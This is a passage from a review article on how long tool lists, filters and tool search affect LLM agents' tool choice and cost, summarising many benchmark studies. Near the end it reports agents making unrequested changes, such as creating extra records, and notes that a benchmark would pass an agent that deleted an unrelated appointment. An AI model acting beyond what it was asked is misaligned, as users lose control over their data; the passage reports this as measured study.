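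The placebo tools did harm by returning misleading results when the agents called them, whereas a distractor on a long list can do harm without being called. Six tools is also a short list. Still, Bellam's results show why the number of tools is a poor guide to which ones to include. Nearly all the benefit came from the embedding search. Once the agents had it, the two connection tools clearly helped only one model, Qwen3-14B, and slightly lowered the accuracy of the smallest model.

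The mere presence of a tool can greatly change an agent's behaviour. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six models 500 simple questions, such as which planet is closest to the Sun. The models answered 98.2% correctly without tools, but only 63.5% when given one related but unnecessary tool, such as an astronomical lookup.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's score fell from 99.4% without tools to 23.4% with a tool, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of cases. For example, it could identify an anemometer, an instrument that measures wind speed, when it had no tools, but when given a weather tool, it replied that it could only provide weather information. Models like this seem to treat the tool list as a complete list of what they are allowed to do. Adding one sentence of instructions about the tool's scope raised Flash-Lite's score to 64.4%. The scores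 of Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model, hardly changed.

The two studies are compatible. Bellam's agents had at least three tools in both of the conditions compared, so the placebo never changed whether an agent had tools. Paturi and colleagues tested the change from no tools to some.

### Separating number, length, similarity and position

Adding tools to a list changes several things at once. The model has more options and more text to read. If the added tools are chosen at random, a longer list is also more likely to contain one that closely resembles the needed tool. The needed tool may also end up further from the beginning or end of the list. An experiment can identify a cause only if it changes one of these factors and holds the others constant.

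| Experiment | What changes together | What it can separate |
|---|---|---|
| Kate and colleagues | Number, text length, chance of a close rival | Position |
| Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor | Number, text length, similar tools | None of these |
| Shen and colleagues | Number, text length | Similarity from number |
| Choi and colleagues | Number, text length | Similarity from number |

None of the four separates the effect of the number of tools from the effect of the amount of text. A researcher could do so by padding a short list with irrelevant text until it was as long as a list of 700 tools, or by shortening the definitions on the long list. If the padded list did as much harm as the long one, the remedy would be to shorten definitions rather than remove tools.

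Very long lists also create a sampling problem. *SLCA-GRPO* (2026) describes a careful design that pads each list to an exact size with either random or similar distractors, but skips any request whose list no longer fits into the model's input. The longest lists are therefore tested on a different set of requests from the shortest, so a difference in results may come from the requests rather than the length of the list.

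Two other experiments help separate the effect of number from that of similarity. *SPRING-5* (2026) compared agents that had one, five or ten tools, which were deliberately unlike each other. With accurate descriptions, the agents got at least 97% of the way to the cheapest possible sequence of calls at every list size. In *EarthVerse* (2026), a test of scientific analysis, agents scored 9.8 points lower with 170 tools than with six. Scores did not fall steadily as the list grew, so the number of tools alone cannot explain the decline. *EarthVerse* attributes it to tools that offer competing methods, with different assumptions about units or variables. An agent may start with one method, lose track of why it chose that method, and then combine its output with results from another.

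### Results from the second half of 2026

Long tool lists hurt capable models less than they used to, but they still hurt small models a lot. The best evidence is from *ToolBottleneckBench* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which tested 21 combinations of model and settings, including recent models such as Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash. The tasks involve invented business records. The list has 8, 32 or 128 tools and always includes the needed ones. The distractors differ from a needed tool only in details such as the region they cover, but the instructions tell the agent how to match the right tools to a code in the request.

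Increasing the number of tools from 8 to 128 lowered the success rate by 17.5 points. The drop was 12.3 points when the list shrank to only the needed tools after the agent's first correct call.

But the surrounding software cut off any reply longer than 1,024 tokens and ended the task. Some models reason in writing before they call a tool, and a longer list can give them more to reason about. The share of attempts cut off rose from 1.6% with eight tools to 13.6% with 128. In the eight of the 21 combinations that never hit the limit, the longer list changed success by less than three points. In the six that hit it most, success fell by an average of 43.7 points. Xu and colleagues then raised the limit sixteenfold for those six, and the loss shrank to 2.7 points. Since they changed only the limit, most of the loss came from cutting the models off before they could act.

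This is another confound, and earlier studies may have overlooked it. A benchmark that records only success or failure would have counted these cut-off replies as failures to choose the right tool. The result is limited because the agents knew how to recognise the right tools. Real tools with vague, overlapping descriptions may still confuse a model, however much room it has to think.

Other recent tests with capable models also found small losses or none. In *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B completed nine of ten tasks with either 42 or 200 tools listed, though ten tasks are too few to detect a modest loss. In *TRACER* (2026), cutting a list of 128 tools to five raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 4.7 points but did not raise Grok-4's. On a banking benchmark, both models did better with the full list.

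The small models in *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026) did worse. Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 67.7% with 15 tools to 50.8% with 120. The newer Qwen3.5-9B started lower, at 44.6%, and fell to 34.5% as its list grew to 240 tools. These losses matter to developers who choose small models to save money or run an agent on a phone or laptop.

Agents can also make errors at steps other than choosing a tool. In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) tested seven models while disrupting different parts of the process, for instance by making the descriptions of similar tools less distinct or by corrupting the results that tools returned. Corrupted results harmed performance the most.

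The first problem with very long tool lists is now often space. In *Beyond Plain MCP*, the definitions of 2,000 tools did not fit into Qwen3.8-27B's input, so the agent could not start. Even the definitions of 200 tools took up about 47,000 tokens each time the model ran. A developer with that many tools may need a filter to save money and space, even if the model would choose well from the full list.

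## Experiments that compare ways of choosing the shortlist

The experiments in the previous section kept the needed tool on the list. A test of a real filter must also count the cases where the filter drops that tool. Some of the best-known results in favour of filtering look weaker when those cases are counted.

### Retrieval against the full list

In an early experiment, Gan and Sun (2025, *RAG-MCP*) gave qwen-max-0125 web-search tasks and counted how often it picked the one MCP server that could do the job. With every server's description in its input, the model was right 13.6% of the time. Narrowing the list by keyword beforehand raised this to 18.2%, and embedding search raised it to 43.1% while halving the length of the input.

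However, the embedding search passed on only its best match. The model didn't have to choose between servers, so the 43% mostly measures how often the search ranked the right server first. The experiment compares a search engine's top pick with a model's pick from a list, so it can't show that the model chooses better from a short list. *MCP-Zero* (2025) describes the method as giving the agent all the tools of the chosen server, so the agent may still have to choose among those.

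The 13.6% is also suspiciously low. The unfiltered input averaged only 2,134 tokens, which leaves room for only a fairly short list. In Kate and colleagues' test, every model reached at least 81% with lists about four times as long or longer, so something other than length probably made Gan and Sun's task hard. Gan and Sun ran 20 trials per method, which can only produce multiples of 5%, so their percentages must involve some further averaging.

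Embedding search can do much better than 43%. *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a search over 121 tools from five MCP servers put a correct tool among the top three for 97.1% of requests. This figure measures only whether a correct tool was on the shortlist, not whether the agent chose it.

### Causal Minimal Tool Filtering

The filter by Suresh Babu and Iyer that looks for the shortest route to the goal is called Causal Minimal Tool Filtering. It relies on a contract for each tool, which lists the tool's preconditions (the information it needs) and its effects (the information it produces). For the request to move the dentist appointment, the filter works like this:

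1. It starts from what the agent knows (the date, a description of the event and the new time) and from the goal, `event_updated`.
2. It finds every tool whose preconditions are met and adds that tool's effects to the known facts. Each tool leads to a new possible state.
3. It repeats this from each new state until one of them contains the goal. Because it tries all one-step sequences before any two-step sequence, the first one it finds is the shortest.
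4. It shows the agent only the first tool in that sequence, here `search_events`. Once the agent has the event's identifier, the filter searches again and shows only `update_event`.

Suresh Babu and Iyer compared six filters on 102 calendar, email and file tasks, with 100 tools and four models. The tools returned prepared outputs, so an unreliable service could not cause a failure. An agent had at most six steps per task.

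| What the agent sees | Tools per step | Tasks completed | Wrong-tool calls per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 100 | 83% | 1.25 | 24,569 |
| Top five by keyword | 5 | 61% | 2.36 | 4,407 |
| Top ten by keyword | 10 | 72% | 1.93 | 5,039 |
| Every tool whose preconditions are met | 5.7 | 65% | 1.98 | 4,354 |
| Every tool on the shortest path | 1.9 | 99% | 0.03 | 2,555 |
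| Only the next tool on that path | 1 | 99% | 0.01 | 2,405 |

Three of the five filters did worse than no filter, even though they cut the list by at least 90%. The two keyword filters probably did worse because they dropped needed tools. Lengthening the shortlist from five tools to ten raised success by 11 points, as expected if the longer shortlist included more of the needed tools.

Missing tools cannot explain the 65% for the filter that checks preconditions. If the contracts are right, the needed tool's preconditions are always met when its turn comes, so the tool should always be on the list. Yet the agents made worse choices from about six tools than from 100. This may be because the filter hides the tools for later steps. At the start of the dentist task, it removes `update_event` but may leave `create_event`, and an agent that sees no way to change an event may decide to create one.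 An agent that sees all 100 tools can read that `update_event` needs an identifier and infer that it must search first. If so, seeing tools it cannot use yet helps an agent plan.

The averages also combine very different models. Nova 2 Lite and Claude Sonnet 4 already completed every task when shown all 100 tools, so the filter could only reduce their token use and wrong calls. For Claude Sonnet 4, it cut the tokens used per task from 24,858 to 1,819. The gain in success came mostly from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, which rose from 48% to 94%. The rest came from Nova 2 Pro Preview, which rose from 83% to 100%.

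### What the 99% measures

The agents in this experiment had to call exactly one visible tool at each step. When the filter showed only one tool, the planning software had already made the agent's choice. When it showed every tool on the shortest path, the agent had little to decide beyond the order of the calls. Because the outputs were prepared in advance, a simple program without a language model would presumably have completed nearly every task by calling whatever tool the filter showed.

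The 99% result therefore shows that a correct plan is enough for models to complete these tasks. It provides little evidence that seeing fewer tools improves a model's judgement.

The filter could plan this well because Suresh Babu and Iyer gave it the starting facts, the goal in symbolic form, and accurate contracts for 100 artificial tools. A real system has to translate the user's words into a goal, which is easy for "move my appointment" and hard for "sort out my week". It also has to handle failed calls. Suppose the search for "dentist" finds nothing because the user saved the appointment under the dentist's surname. The agent has learned nothing new, so the filter will again offer only `search_events`. Suresh Babu and Iyer suggest adding a few recovery tools when a call fails or when it is unclear what the agent knows.

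Writing the contracts is another obstacle. In principle, software could derive them from tool definitions by matching one tool's outputs to another's inputs. But Zhang (2026) collected the 257 tools of 28 real MCP servers for *Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents*, and none of the definitions described the tool's output. Such a program therefore found no links, and a language model had to propose them instead.

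The comparison with keyword filters is also too easy, because matching words is a weak way to rank tools. Repantis and colleagues found that a keyword ranking put the right tool first for only 33% of requests on the MetaTool benchmark, compared with 60% for an embedding model. None of the six filters in Suresh Babu and Iyer's test used embeddings, so the test can't show how much causal filtering adds to ordinary embedding search.

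### Varying the length of the list

Repantis and colleagues trained a small program to show one tool when the match is obvious and more when it is doubtful. The program goes down a ranked list one tool at a time and decides after each whether to stop, based on the similarity scores so far and the length of the list. In training, it received a reward only if the list contained the right tool. The reward was the list's Bits-over-Random score, minus a small penalty for each step. In a registry of 370 tools, that score is 8.5 bits for a list of one tool, 5.7 for seven and 2.9 for 50.

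| Test | Adaptive list: average tools | Adaptive list: coverage | Fixed list: tools | Fixed list: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, keyword ranking | 7.4 | 90.3% | 50 | 90.8% |
| BFCL, embedding ranking | 1.4 | 85.0% | 5 | 97.5% |
| ToolBench, embedding ranking | 4.4 | 61.9% | 5 | 64.7% |

In its best result, shown in the first row, the adaptive list achieved almost the same coverage as a fixed list seven times as long. Most of the gain seems to come from varying the length rather than from Bits-over-Random. When Repantis and colleagues trained the program with a simpler reward that shrank as the list grew, it covered 88.9% with 6.4 tools. The difference between that result and the first row is within the variation between training runs.

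On ToolBench, the adaptive list did better than the fixed list of five on hard requests, those for which the ranking put the right tool between sixth and 20th. It included the right tool for 16.7% of them, or about 13 of the 76 hard requests among the 600 tested. The fixed list scored 0% by definition, because it stops at the fifth tool. The fixed list covered all 116 requests where the right tool ranked second to fifth, but the adaptive list stopped too early on about 30 of them, so its overall coverage was lower. Each request came with a preselected set of 50 candidates that always included the right tool, so searching all 3,251 tools would be harder.

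The second row shows a problem with the reward. The embedding ranking put the right tool first for 93 of the 120 test requests (77.5%). Always showing only the top-ranked tool would therefore earn an average of 6.6 bits, while always showing the top five would earn 6.1, even though the longer list includes the right tool for 97.5% of requests. A program that maximises this reward will often leave out the right tool to keep the list short. That may suit a developer who pays heavily for every extra tool on the list, but few users would choose it.

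Repantis and colleagues also tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose better from the adaptive lists on BFCL. Its selection accuracy was 93.1%, compared with 87.1% for the fixed list of five discussed earlier. Neither figure counts the requests for which the list lacked the right tool, and including them reverses the order:

| List | Coverage | Selection accuracy | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
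| Adaptive, 2.2 tools on average | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| Fixed, 5 tools | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |

Claude picked the right tool for only two more of the 120 requests with the fixed list than with the adaptive one. When the right tool ranked first, Claude picked it 75 times with the adaptive list and 74 times with the fixed one. When it ranked second to fifth, Claude picked it 11 times with the adaptive list and 14 times with the fixed one. So shortening the list prevented about one confusion and caused a net loss of about three correct choices. The adaptive program in this test was a retrained version that stopped much earlier than the one that showed 7.4 tools, so nobody has measured how well Claude would choose from those longer lists.

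With the embedding ranking, Claude's accuracy was 96.1% when it chose from the adaptive lists and 84.6% when it chose from the fixed ones. If coverage was the same as in the earlier embedding test (85.0% for adaptive lists and 97.5% for fixed ones), overall accuracy would be about 82% for both methods.

### Asking the model twice

*Prune 'n Predict* (Vishwakarma, Mishler and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction to narrow the list based on the model's own first answer. It presents the tools as a multiple-choice question and records the probability the model gives each letter. It removes tools whose probability is below the threshold for 95% coverage, gives the remaining tools new letters, and asks the model again. If only one tool remains, or none was removed, the first answer stands.

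The test used ToolAlpaca, a collection of simulated tool-use cases, and three small models from 2024. The table shows accuracy before and after pruning. Cases in which pruning removed the right tool count as errors, so the accuracy figures are overall success rates.

| Tools offered | Llama 3 8B | Phi-3 mini | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 91.5% → 91.9% | 92.8% → 92.6% | 93.5% → 93.1% |
| 10 | 85.2% → 88.7% | 87.5% → 90.9% | 87.7% → 89.6% |
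| 15 | 81.4% → 87.9% | 86.0% → 89.3% | 88.0% → 88.6% |

Pruning made no clear difference with four tools. With 10 or 15, it usually added two to six points, although Gemma's gain with 15 tools was not statistically significant. Vishwakarma and colleagues also trained a separate scoring model to produce shorter lists with about the same coverage. Using these lists added at most one more point.

These gains are surprising because the model always answers with its most probable option, and pruning removes only less probable ones. Under Luce's rule, the odds between the remaining tools would stay the same, so the second answer would always match the first. The gains are therefore further evidence that unlikely options can disturb a model's choice. The new letters may also have helped, since models sometimes favour particular letters.

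Asking the model twice saves no input, because it must read the full list the first time. A cheaper program can prune the list instead. Vishwakarma and colleagues tried this on a related problem, in which GPT-4 writes a database query and a filter decides which tables it sees. GPT-4 got 32% of 200 queries right when it saw every table, about seven on average. A filter based on ordinary embedding similarity removed only about one table on average, but it kept all the needed tables in just 88% of cases, and accuracy fell to 29.5%. A conformal filter left fewer than three tables and kept all the needed ones in 92% of cases, and accuracy was 32.5%. That is only one more correct query than with no filter, so the main benefit was a 45% lower cost.

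In *The Bitter Lesson of Diffusion Language Models for Agentic Workflows*, Lu, Ding and colleagues (2026) told a model to list the relevant tools before each turn. On 200 multi-turn BFCL tasks, this raised the success rate of an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model from 12.5% to 18.5%, and that of Ministral 8B from 4% to 13.5%. But when a weaker model chose the shortlist for Qwen, its success rate fell to 10%, lower than with no shortlist.

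Lu and colleagues also left the tool list unfiltered and used a second pass to repair badly written calls. This raised Ministral's score to 16.5%, more than the filter had. At least some of the failures that a filter appears to fix may therefore have little to do with choosing tools.

### Tasks that need several tools together

Most of the filters described so far judge each tool separately, which can fail when a task needs several. In *Tools Are Not Islands*, Hong, Dong and colleagues (2026) give the example of a traveller who asks for flights to Tokyo, a hotel, a weather forecast and a currency conversion. Because most of the wording is about the flight, an embedding search scores three flight tools at 0.92, 0.89 and 0.87, the hotel tool at 0.80, the weather tool at 0.55 and the currency tool at 0.32. A shortlist of the top four leaves out the weather and currency tools, so the agent can't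 complete half of the request.

The relevant measure is completeness, the share of requests for which every needed tool is on the list. It falls quickly as the number of needed tools grows, as coverage does over a task with many steps. Zhang measured completeness on 7,961 requests from a collection of tool-search tests. Depending on the method, a list of ten tools was complete for 58% to 67% of requests that needed one tool, but for only 8% to 17% of those that needed four or more. The embedding model that did best on single-tool requests did worse than other methods on requests that needed several, so relying on a benchmark made up mostly of single-tool requests can lead developers to choose the wrong filter.

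Hong and colleagues' system, HYSET, scores whole sets of tools. It first picks 20 candidates, then scores all 21,699 possible sets of one to five tools. The score combines how well the tools fit the request with how well each pair of tools fits together, based on which tools were used together in past tasks. A pair's score depends on the size of the set. For example, weather and currency tools appear together in 23% of ToolBench's four-tool sets but in only 0.4% of its two-tool sets.

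For 77.6% of 600 ToolBench requests, HYSET's top five tools included every tool the request needed, compared with 70.0% for the best earlier method. The agent completed 69.7% of tasks with HYSET's shortlist, compared with 64.1% for the best earlier method on that measure. But HYSET had also learned from trial runs of the agent, and the other methods had not. When Hong and colleagues gave two of the strongest other methods the same extra training, the agent completed 66.9% of tasks with the better one. HYSET kept most of its lead in finding every needed tool, but its lead in completed tasks shrank to about three percentage points.

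ToolBench also provides about 200,000 requests with known tool sets as training data, and few developers have anywhere near that much. Zhang compared several methods using far less data, on two collections of harder tasks, AppWorld and MCP-Bench. AppWorld simulates everyday apps with 456 functions, and a typical request needs six of them. MCP-Bench uses the 257 real MCP tools. The table shows how often a list of up to 16 tools included every tool the request needed.

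| Method | AppWorld | MCP-Bench | Model calls per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 0% | 13% | 0 |
| Embedding search (the better of two models) | 6% | 33% | 0 |
| Splitting the request into parts and searching for each | 4% | 36% | 1 |
| Following links between tools (Graph-of-Skills) | 10% | 24% | 0 |
| A model browsing the tools app by app (AnyTool) | 30% | 40% | 31–38 |
| Ranking trained on past tool sets (COLT) | 33% | 58% | 0 |

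COLT needed only 75 to 90 example requests, but they had to involve the same registry. AnyTool needed no examples but took about five minutes per request. A simplified version of HYSET, trained on the same few examples and without the trial runs, completed no AppWorld lists. Zhang warns that this doesn't represent the full system.

COLT and AnyTool, the two best methods, failed in different ways. On AppWorld, 58% of the functions that COLT missed ranked between 17th and 50th, so showing 50 functions instead of 16 would have included them. This may be an easy improvement, since capable models seem to lose little accuracy with a few dozen tools. AnyTool usually found the function that the request named but missed others that supply its inputs, such as the one that logs in to the app. A causal filter is designed to find these if someone has written the contracts.

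Zhang then tested an agent built on the model DeepSeek-V3.2 on 60 AppWorld tasks. The agent received the 16 functions COLT chose for each task, and the software rejected calls to any others. It completed all 21 tasks for which the list included every required function, but only two of the 39 for which it did not, which is a recovery rate of about 5% in the earlier formula. Those 39 tasks may have been harder, but the agent completed 26 of them when it had exactly the functions they required, so difficulty explains only part of the gap.

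Overall, the agent completed 23 of 60 tasks with COLT's list and 46 with the ideal one. Zhang did not test the agent without a filter, although the definitions of all 456 functions take up about 65,000 tokens and would have fitted into the model's input. AnyTool used about 100,000 tokens to choose a list, but an agent without a filter would have to process all the definitions again at every step.

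## Agents that search for their own tools: tests and reports from products in use

A filter that runs once, before the agent starts, has to predict from the user's request every tool the task will need. If it leaves one out, the agent usually cannot get it later. An agent that can search the registry can find the missing tool partway through the task, but only if it detects that a tool is missing.

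### How a tool search works

With Anthropic's search tool, the request to move the dentist appointment would go like this:

1. The application marks most tools as deferred, which keeps their definitions out of the model's input. Anthropic recommends leaving the three to five most used tools loaded.
2. The model writes a query such as "find calendar event". The search compares it with the names and descriptions of the deferred tools and of their inputs.
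3. The software adds the definitions of the matching tools, five at most unless the model asks for more.
4. The model calls one of them or searches again. Definitions it has already found stay in the conversation, so if `update_event` came up in the first search, the model can call it later without a second one.

An agent that searches for its own tools does part of the filter's job and can fail in new ways. It may not search at all, perhaps because a loaded tool looks close enough. For example, if `create_event` is always loaded, an agent may never look for `update_event`. It may also search for the wrong words. Anthropic's built-in search matches words or text patterns, so a query for "appointment" finds nothing if every description uses "event" instead. The search then returns an empty list rather than an error, and the agent may conclude that no such tool exists.

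An agent may also fail to search because nothing indicates that there are more tools to find, just as people overlook functions that a program hides. To prevent this, Anthropic suggests listing the available categories in the agent's instructions, for example by saying that it can search for Slack and GitHub tools. It also suggests writing tool descriptions in the words users would use, and starting the names of related tools with the same prefix so that one search finds the whole group.

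### Finding a tool and then using it

Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *MM-ToolSandBox*, measured how often agents find the tools they need. They built simulated phone apps with 511 tools and wrote 258 tasks involving pictures, such as filling a shopping cart with the right quantities based on product photos. The agents looked for tools with a simple keyword search, which they used six or seven times per task. The table compares the tools the agents found and called with those in one reference solution for each task.

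| Model | Needed tools found | Needed tools called | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.9% | 81.0% | 48.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.9% | 80.6% | 33.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 41.5% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 80.0% | 72.9% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 77.6% | 71.5% | 35.3% |
| GLM 4.6V | 70.4% | 66.9% | 19.0% |

Every model called more than 90% of the needed tools that it found. Opus never called 19% of the needed tools. It had failed to find about two-thirds of these and had found the rest but not called them.

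But an agent that misses a tool in the reference solution may still complete the task another way. Kimi found a share of the needed tools about seven percentage points lower than GPT-5.4 did, yet completed the same share of tasks. Opus and Sonnet found almost the same share of the tools, but their completion rates differed by 15 points. Ma and colleagues conclude that finding tools is not what holds the strong models back. In about half of those models' failures, the agent followed the right steps but misread a picture. Better search would probably help weaker models such as GLM more.

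Ma and colleagues also merged the 511 tools into 276, then 165, then 30 broader ones that could do all the same things. Success showed no clear trend as the list got shorter. GPT-5.4 took fewer steps with 30 tools than with 511 (23 instead of 28), while Qwen took more (61 instead of 50). Few other experiments shorten the list without hiding any function, and this one found no sign that a shorter list helps in itself. But broader tools probably have more complicated inputs, which could cancel out a benefit.

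Small models can have the opposite problem, finding the tools they need but then failing to choose them. *ToolSearcher* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2026) used a registry of more than 16,000 functions from StableToolBench, a later version of ToolBench. The model could search up to eight times, with five results per search, and then had to name the tools the request needed. Qwen2.5-7B found 72% of the needed tools in its searches but named only 11% in its answers.

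Dai and colleagues then trained the model by trial and error. They rewarded it for each search that found a needed tool for the first time, and for a correct final answer once it had found them all. After training, it found slightly fewer of the needed tools (68%) but named 51%. When they kept only the reward for the answer, the model averaged two rounds of searching instead of four and found 46% of the needed tools. An agent may therefore search too little because its training never rewarded searching.

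Much larger models without this training did only slightly better. GPT-5.5 named 57% of the needed tools and got the whole set exactly right for 34% of requests. Some answers marked wrong may have been usable, since a registry of 16,000 functions is likely to have several that do the same job, and the answer key may not list them all.

### Repeated searches or one long list

Mazhar, Maekawa and Bhutani (2026) compare repeated and one-shot search most directly, in *Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively*. They combined the tools of two benchmarks into a registry of 1,897. Some agents received the 50, 250 or 500 tools that best matched the request and could not ask for more. Others used the method from *MCP-Zero*, in which the agent describes a missing tool whenever it needs one and receives 50 matches.

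A third group used BRIA, the paper's own method, which also searches repeatedly. When several options look plausible, BRIA tries each in a separate copy of the task and keeps only the useful results. The figures cover 75 tasks from each benchmark and are listed in the order GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash.

| What the agent gets | PlanBench-XL, tasks completed | MCP-Atlas, average score |
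|---|---|---|
| One list of 50 tools | 0%, 0%, 0% | 48, 57, 64 |
| One list of 500 tools | 19%, 31%, 23% | 60, 59, 72 |
| Repeated search (MCP-Zero) | 19%, 37%, 32% | 60, 75, 79 |
| Repeated search with separate trials (BRIA) | 23%, 37%, 39% | 62, 90, 82 |
| Only the needed tools | 76%, 100%, 100% | 66, 72, 78 |

PlanBench-XL shows why a single search can fail completely. Its tasks concern a made-up retailer and need chains of at least five tools. In one, a user gives a shipment number and asks when a refund went through. The agent must get from the shipment to the order, then to the return request, the internal review and the refund. Each step supplies the number needed for the next. The user's question doesn't mention internal reviews, so a search based on it is unlikely to find that tool. But an agent that searches again once it has the review number can ask for a tool that turns it into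 a refund number.

Repeated search did not always beat a long list of tools. GPT-6 Luna did no better with MCP-Zero than with a list of 500 tools on either benchmark. The other two models gained between 7 and 16 points, but seven points on PlanBench-XL is only five tasks. Weak models may do worse when they search for themselves. In Dai and colleagues' test, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B named 29% of the needed tools when it received 100 search results at once, but 11% when it ran its own searches.

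A small change to the search also helped. If an agent repeats a query, BRIA leaves out the tools the agent has already seen and returns the next-best matches. Without this feature, GPT-6 Luna completed 16% of the PlanBench-XL tasks instead of 23%. BRIA's separate trials are harder to apply widely. Mazhar and colleagues limit these trials to tools that only read data, because an agent can't safely try out a payment tool to see whether it is the right one.

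On PlanBench-XL, search was the main obstacle. The models completed 76% to 100% of tasks when given only the tools they needed, but no more than 39% when they had to search. On the full set of 327 tasks, GPT-6 Luna found every tool for a complete solution on only 83 tasks with BRIA and 68 with MCP-Zero. The strongest models tested by Ma and colleagues had far less trouble finding tools. The tasks in that study involved everyday apps, whose functions are easier to guess from a request than the internal steps of a retailer's refund process.

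Giving an agent only the tools it needs does not always produce the highest score. On MCP-Atlas, Gemini scored 72 with only the needed tools and 90 with BRIA. Mazhar and colleagues attribute the difference to BRIA's separate trials, which help the agent avoid mistakes in using the tools. The wider choice of tools may also have helped, since an agent limited to the needed tools has no alternative when one of them works poorly.

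Agents also misjudge when to stop looking. FitText, another method in the study, rewrites each query three times before it uses the results. On PlanBench-XL it used up its search allowance in 52 to 68 of the 75 runs, depending on the model. GPT-6 Luna tended to give up too soon. It failed 18 of the 75 tasks even when its list contained only the needed tools, and in 15 of those it wrongly concluded that no tool could finish the job. An agent that has to search has even more reason to think that a tool doesn't exist.

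### The unneeded tools that a search brings in

Repeated searching also fills the set of tools the agent sees with distractors. *Δτ-Bench* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a registry of 799 to 892 tools that changes over six versions. Tools are renamed, split, merged or removed between versions, and some descriptions are deliberately incomplete or out of date.

GPT-5.5 running inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, did best. It completed 42% of the tasks and found 90% of the relevant tools, but only 20% of the tools it brought into view were relevant. Without Codex, GPT-5.5 completed 32% of the tasks and found 81% of the relevant tools. All nine systems in the test had almost the same proportion of unneeded tools, so that proportion can't explain why some did better than others. The systems that found more of the relevant tools generally completed more tasks, though this may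 only mean that better models are better at both.

Qiao and colleagues then gave an older model, DeepSeek-V3.2, progressively cleaner lists:

1. the results of its normal search
2. the results of a search limited to the right subject area
3. every tool that the task had used in any version of the registry
4. only the relevant tools from the current version

Success rose at each step. The second and third lists probably included more of the needed tools as well as fewer distractors, so better coverage could explain those gains. The third and fourth lists both contained every tool the task needed, so the last gain must come from removing tools. The removed tools were outdated or overlapping versions of the needed ones, the kind of close distractor that should, in theory, do the most harm. Telling the model the best order to call the tools in brought no further improvement.

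In another of their experiments, a second model picked tools for the agent at the start of each task. Success rose by 8.65 percentage points when this second model could also search again during the task. The result supports updating the tool list during a task, but it doesn't show that agents would search at the right times on their own, because the second model ran the searches.

Δτ-Bench cannot be used to determine whether agents that search for tools make more unwanted changes, because it counts a task as complete if all the required changes appear in the database, even if the agent made others too. An agent that moved the dentist appointment and deleted a different one would pass. Ma and colleagues did check for such side effects, and found that in 9% of Opus 4.5's failures and 13% of GPT-5.4's, the only fault was that the agent had done something nobody asked for, such as creating an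 extra record. They did not compare these rates with those of agents that saw every tool from the start.

### The cost of tool definitions

Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives the example of five MCP servers with 58 tools, whose definitions take up about 55,000 tokens before the user has typed anything. The number of tools is a poor guide to how many tokens their definitions take. Slack's 11 tools take 21,000 tokens, while GitHub's 35 take 26,000. The largest set of definitions Anthropic mentions from its own work took 134,000 tokens.

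In another of Anthropic's examples, tool search cuts the starting input from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700, including the few definitions the model then looks up. But each search adds a step, so Anthropic advises against tool search for agents that have fewer than ten tools or use all their tools in every session.

A shorter tool list isn't always cheaper. Many providers use prompt caching: they store their processing of a request and charge less if the next request begins with the same text. Zha, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *CacheRouter* that tool definitions come near the beginning, so changing the list forfeits the discount on nearly everything after it. DeepSeek, for example, charges about a thirtieth of the normal price for a stored token.

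Suppose the full list takes 55,000 tokens and the conversation so far takes 20,000. If the list stays the same, resending all 75,000 tokens costs as much as sending 2,500 new ones. If a filter shows a different 3,000-token shortlist at each step, each request costs the full price of 23,000 tokens, about nine times as much. The full list costs far more on the first request but becomes cheaper in total within three more. The saving is smaller with providers that give a smaller discount for resent tokens.

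Anthropic's tool search mostly avoids this problem because it adds new definitions later in the conversation and leaves the beginning unchanged. Zha and colleagues propose a different solution. The main agent always has the same few tools, one of which passes a request to a second model. That model searches the registry, picks a tool, runs it and returns the result. In a 30-turn conversation, 95% of the input tokens qualified for the caching discount, which cut the input cost to 8% of what it would have been without caching. A full tool list that never changed would also have qualified for the discount, so this comparison overstates the design's advantage. The design also has a safety drawback, because the main agent never sees the definition of the tool that the second model picks and so can't reject a bad choice before the tool runs.

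### What companies report about their own systems

Microsoft Research's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* describes a survey of 1,470 public MCP servers. Most had four tools or fewer, but the largest had 256 and the next ten had more than 100 each. OpenAI accepts at most 128 tools in a request, so the largest server exceeds the limit by itself. For most users, a long tool list will come from connecting many small servers.

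The survey also found 775 tools whose names clashed with other tools' names. The name `search` appeared on 32 servers. In *Tool-space Interference*, a talk about the same survey, Easterbrook and Payne explain that model providers reject a request if two tools in it share a name. The MCP specification recommends prefixes, which solve this but don't help an agent choose between `web_search`, `search_web` and `google_search`. Tool search may not help much, because a query about searching the web could return five near-copies and leave no room for other tools.

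Microsoft Research also ran many of the tools. The servers did not mark 5,983 of the results as errors, but a language model classified 3,536 of those as containing an error. One web search tool returned only the words "error: job". An agent can therefore find the right tool and still receive an error that looks like an ordinary result. Some of these errors may have occurred because the researchers had no login for the service.

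The survey dates from the summer of 2025, and the number of public servers has grown greatly since. It did not test how well agents choose among tools, so it shows that clashing names are common but not how many wrong-tool calls they cause. GitHub's server had 91 tools at the time of the survey. GitHub also offers smaller subsets and lets agents switch on groups of tools as needed, and Microsoft's code editor VS Code groups tools in a similar way. Microsoft Research calls these groupings promising but gives no results for them.

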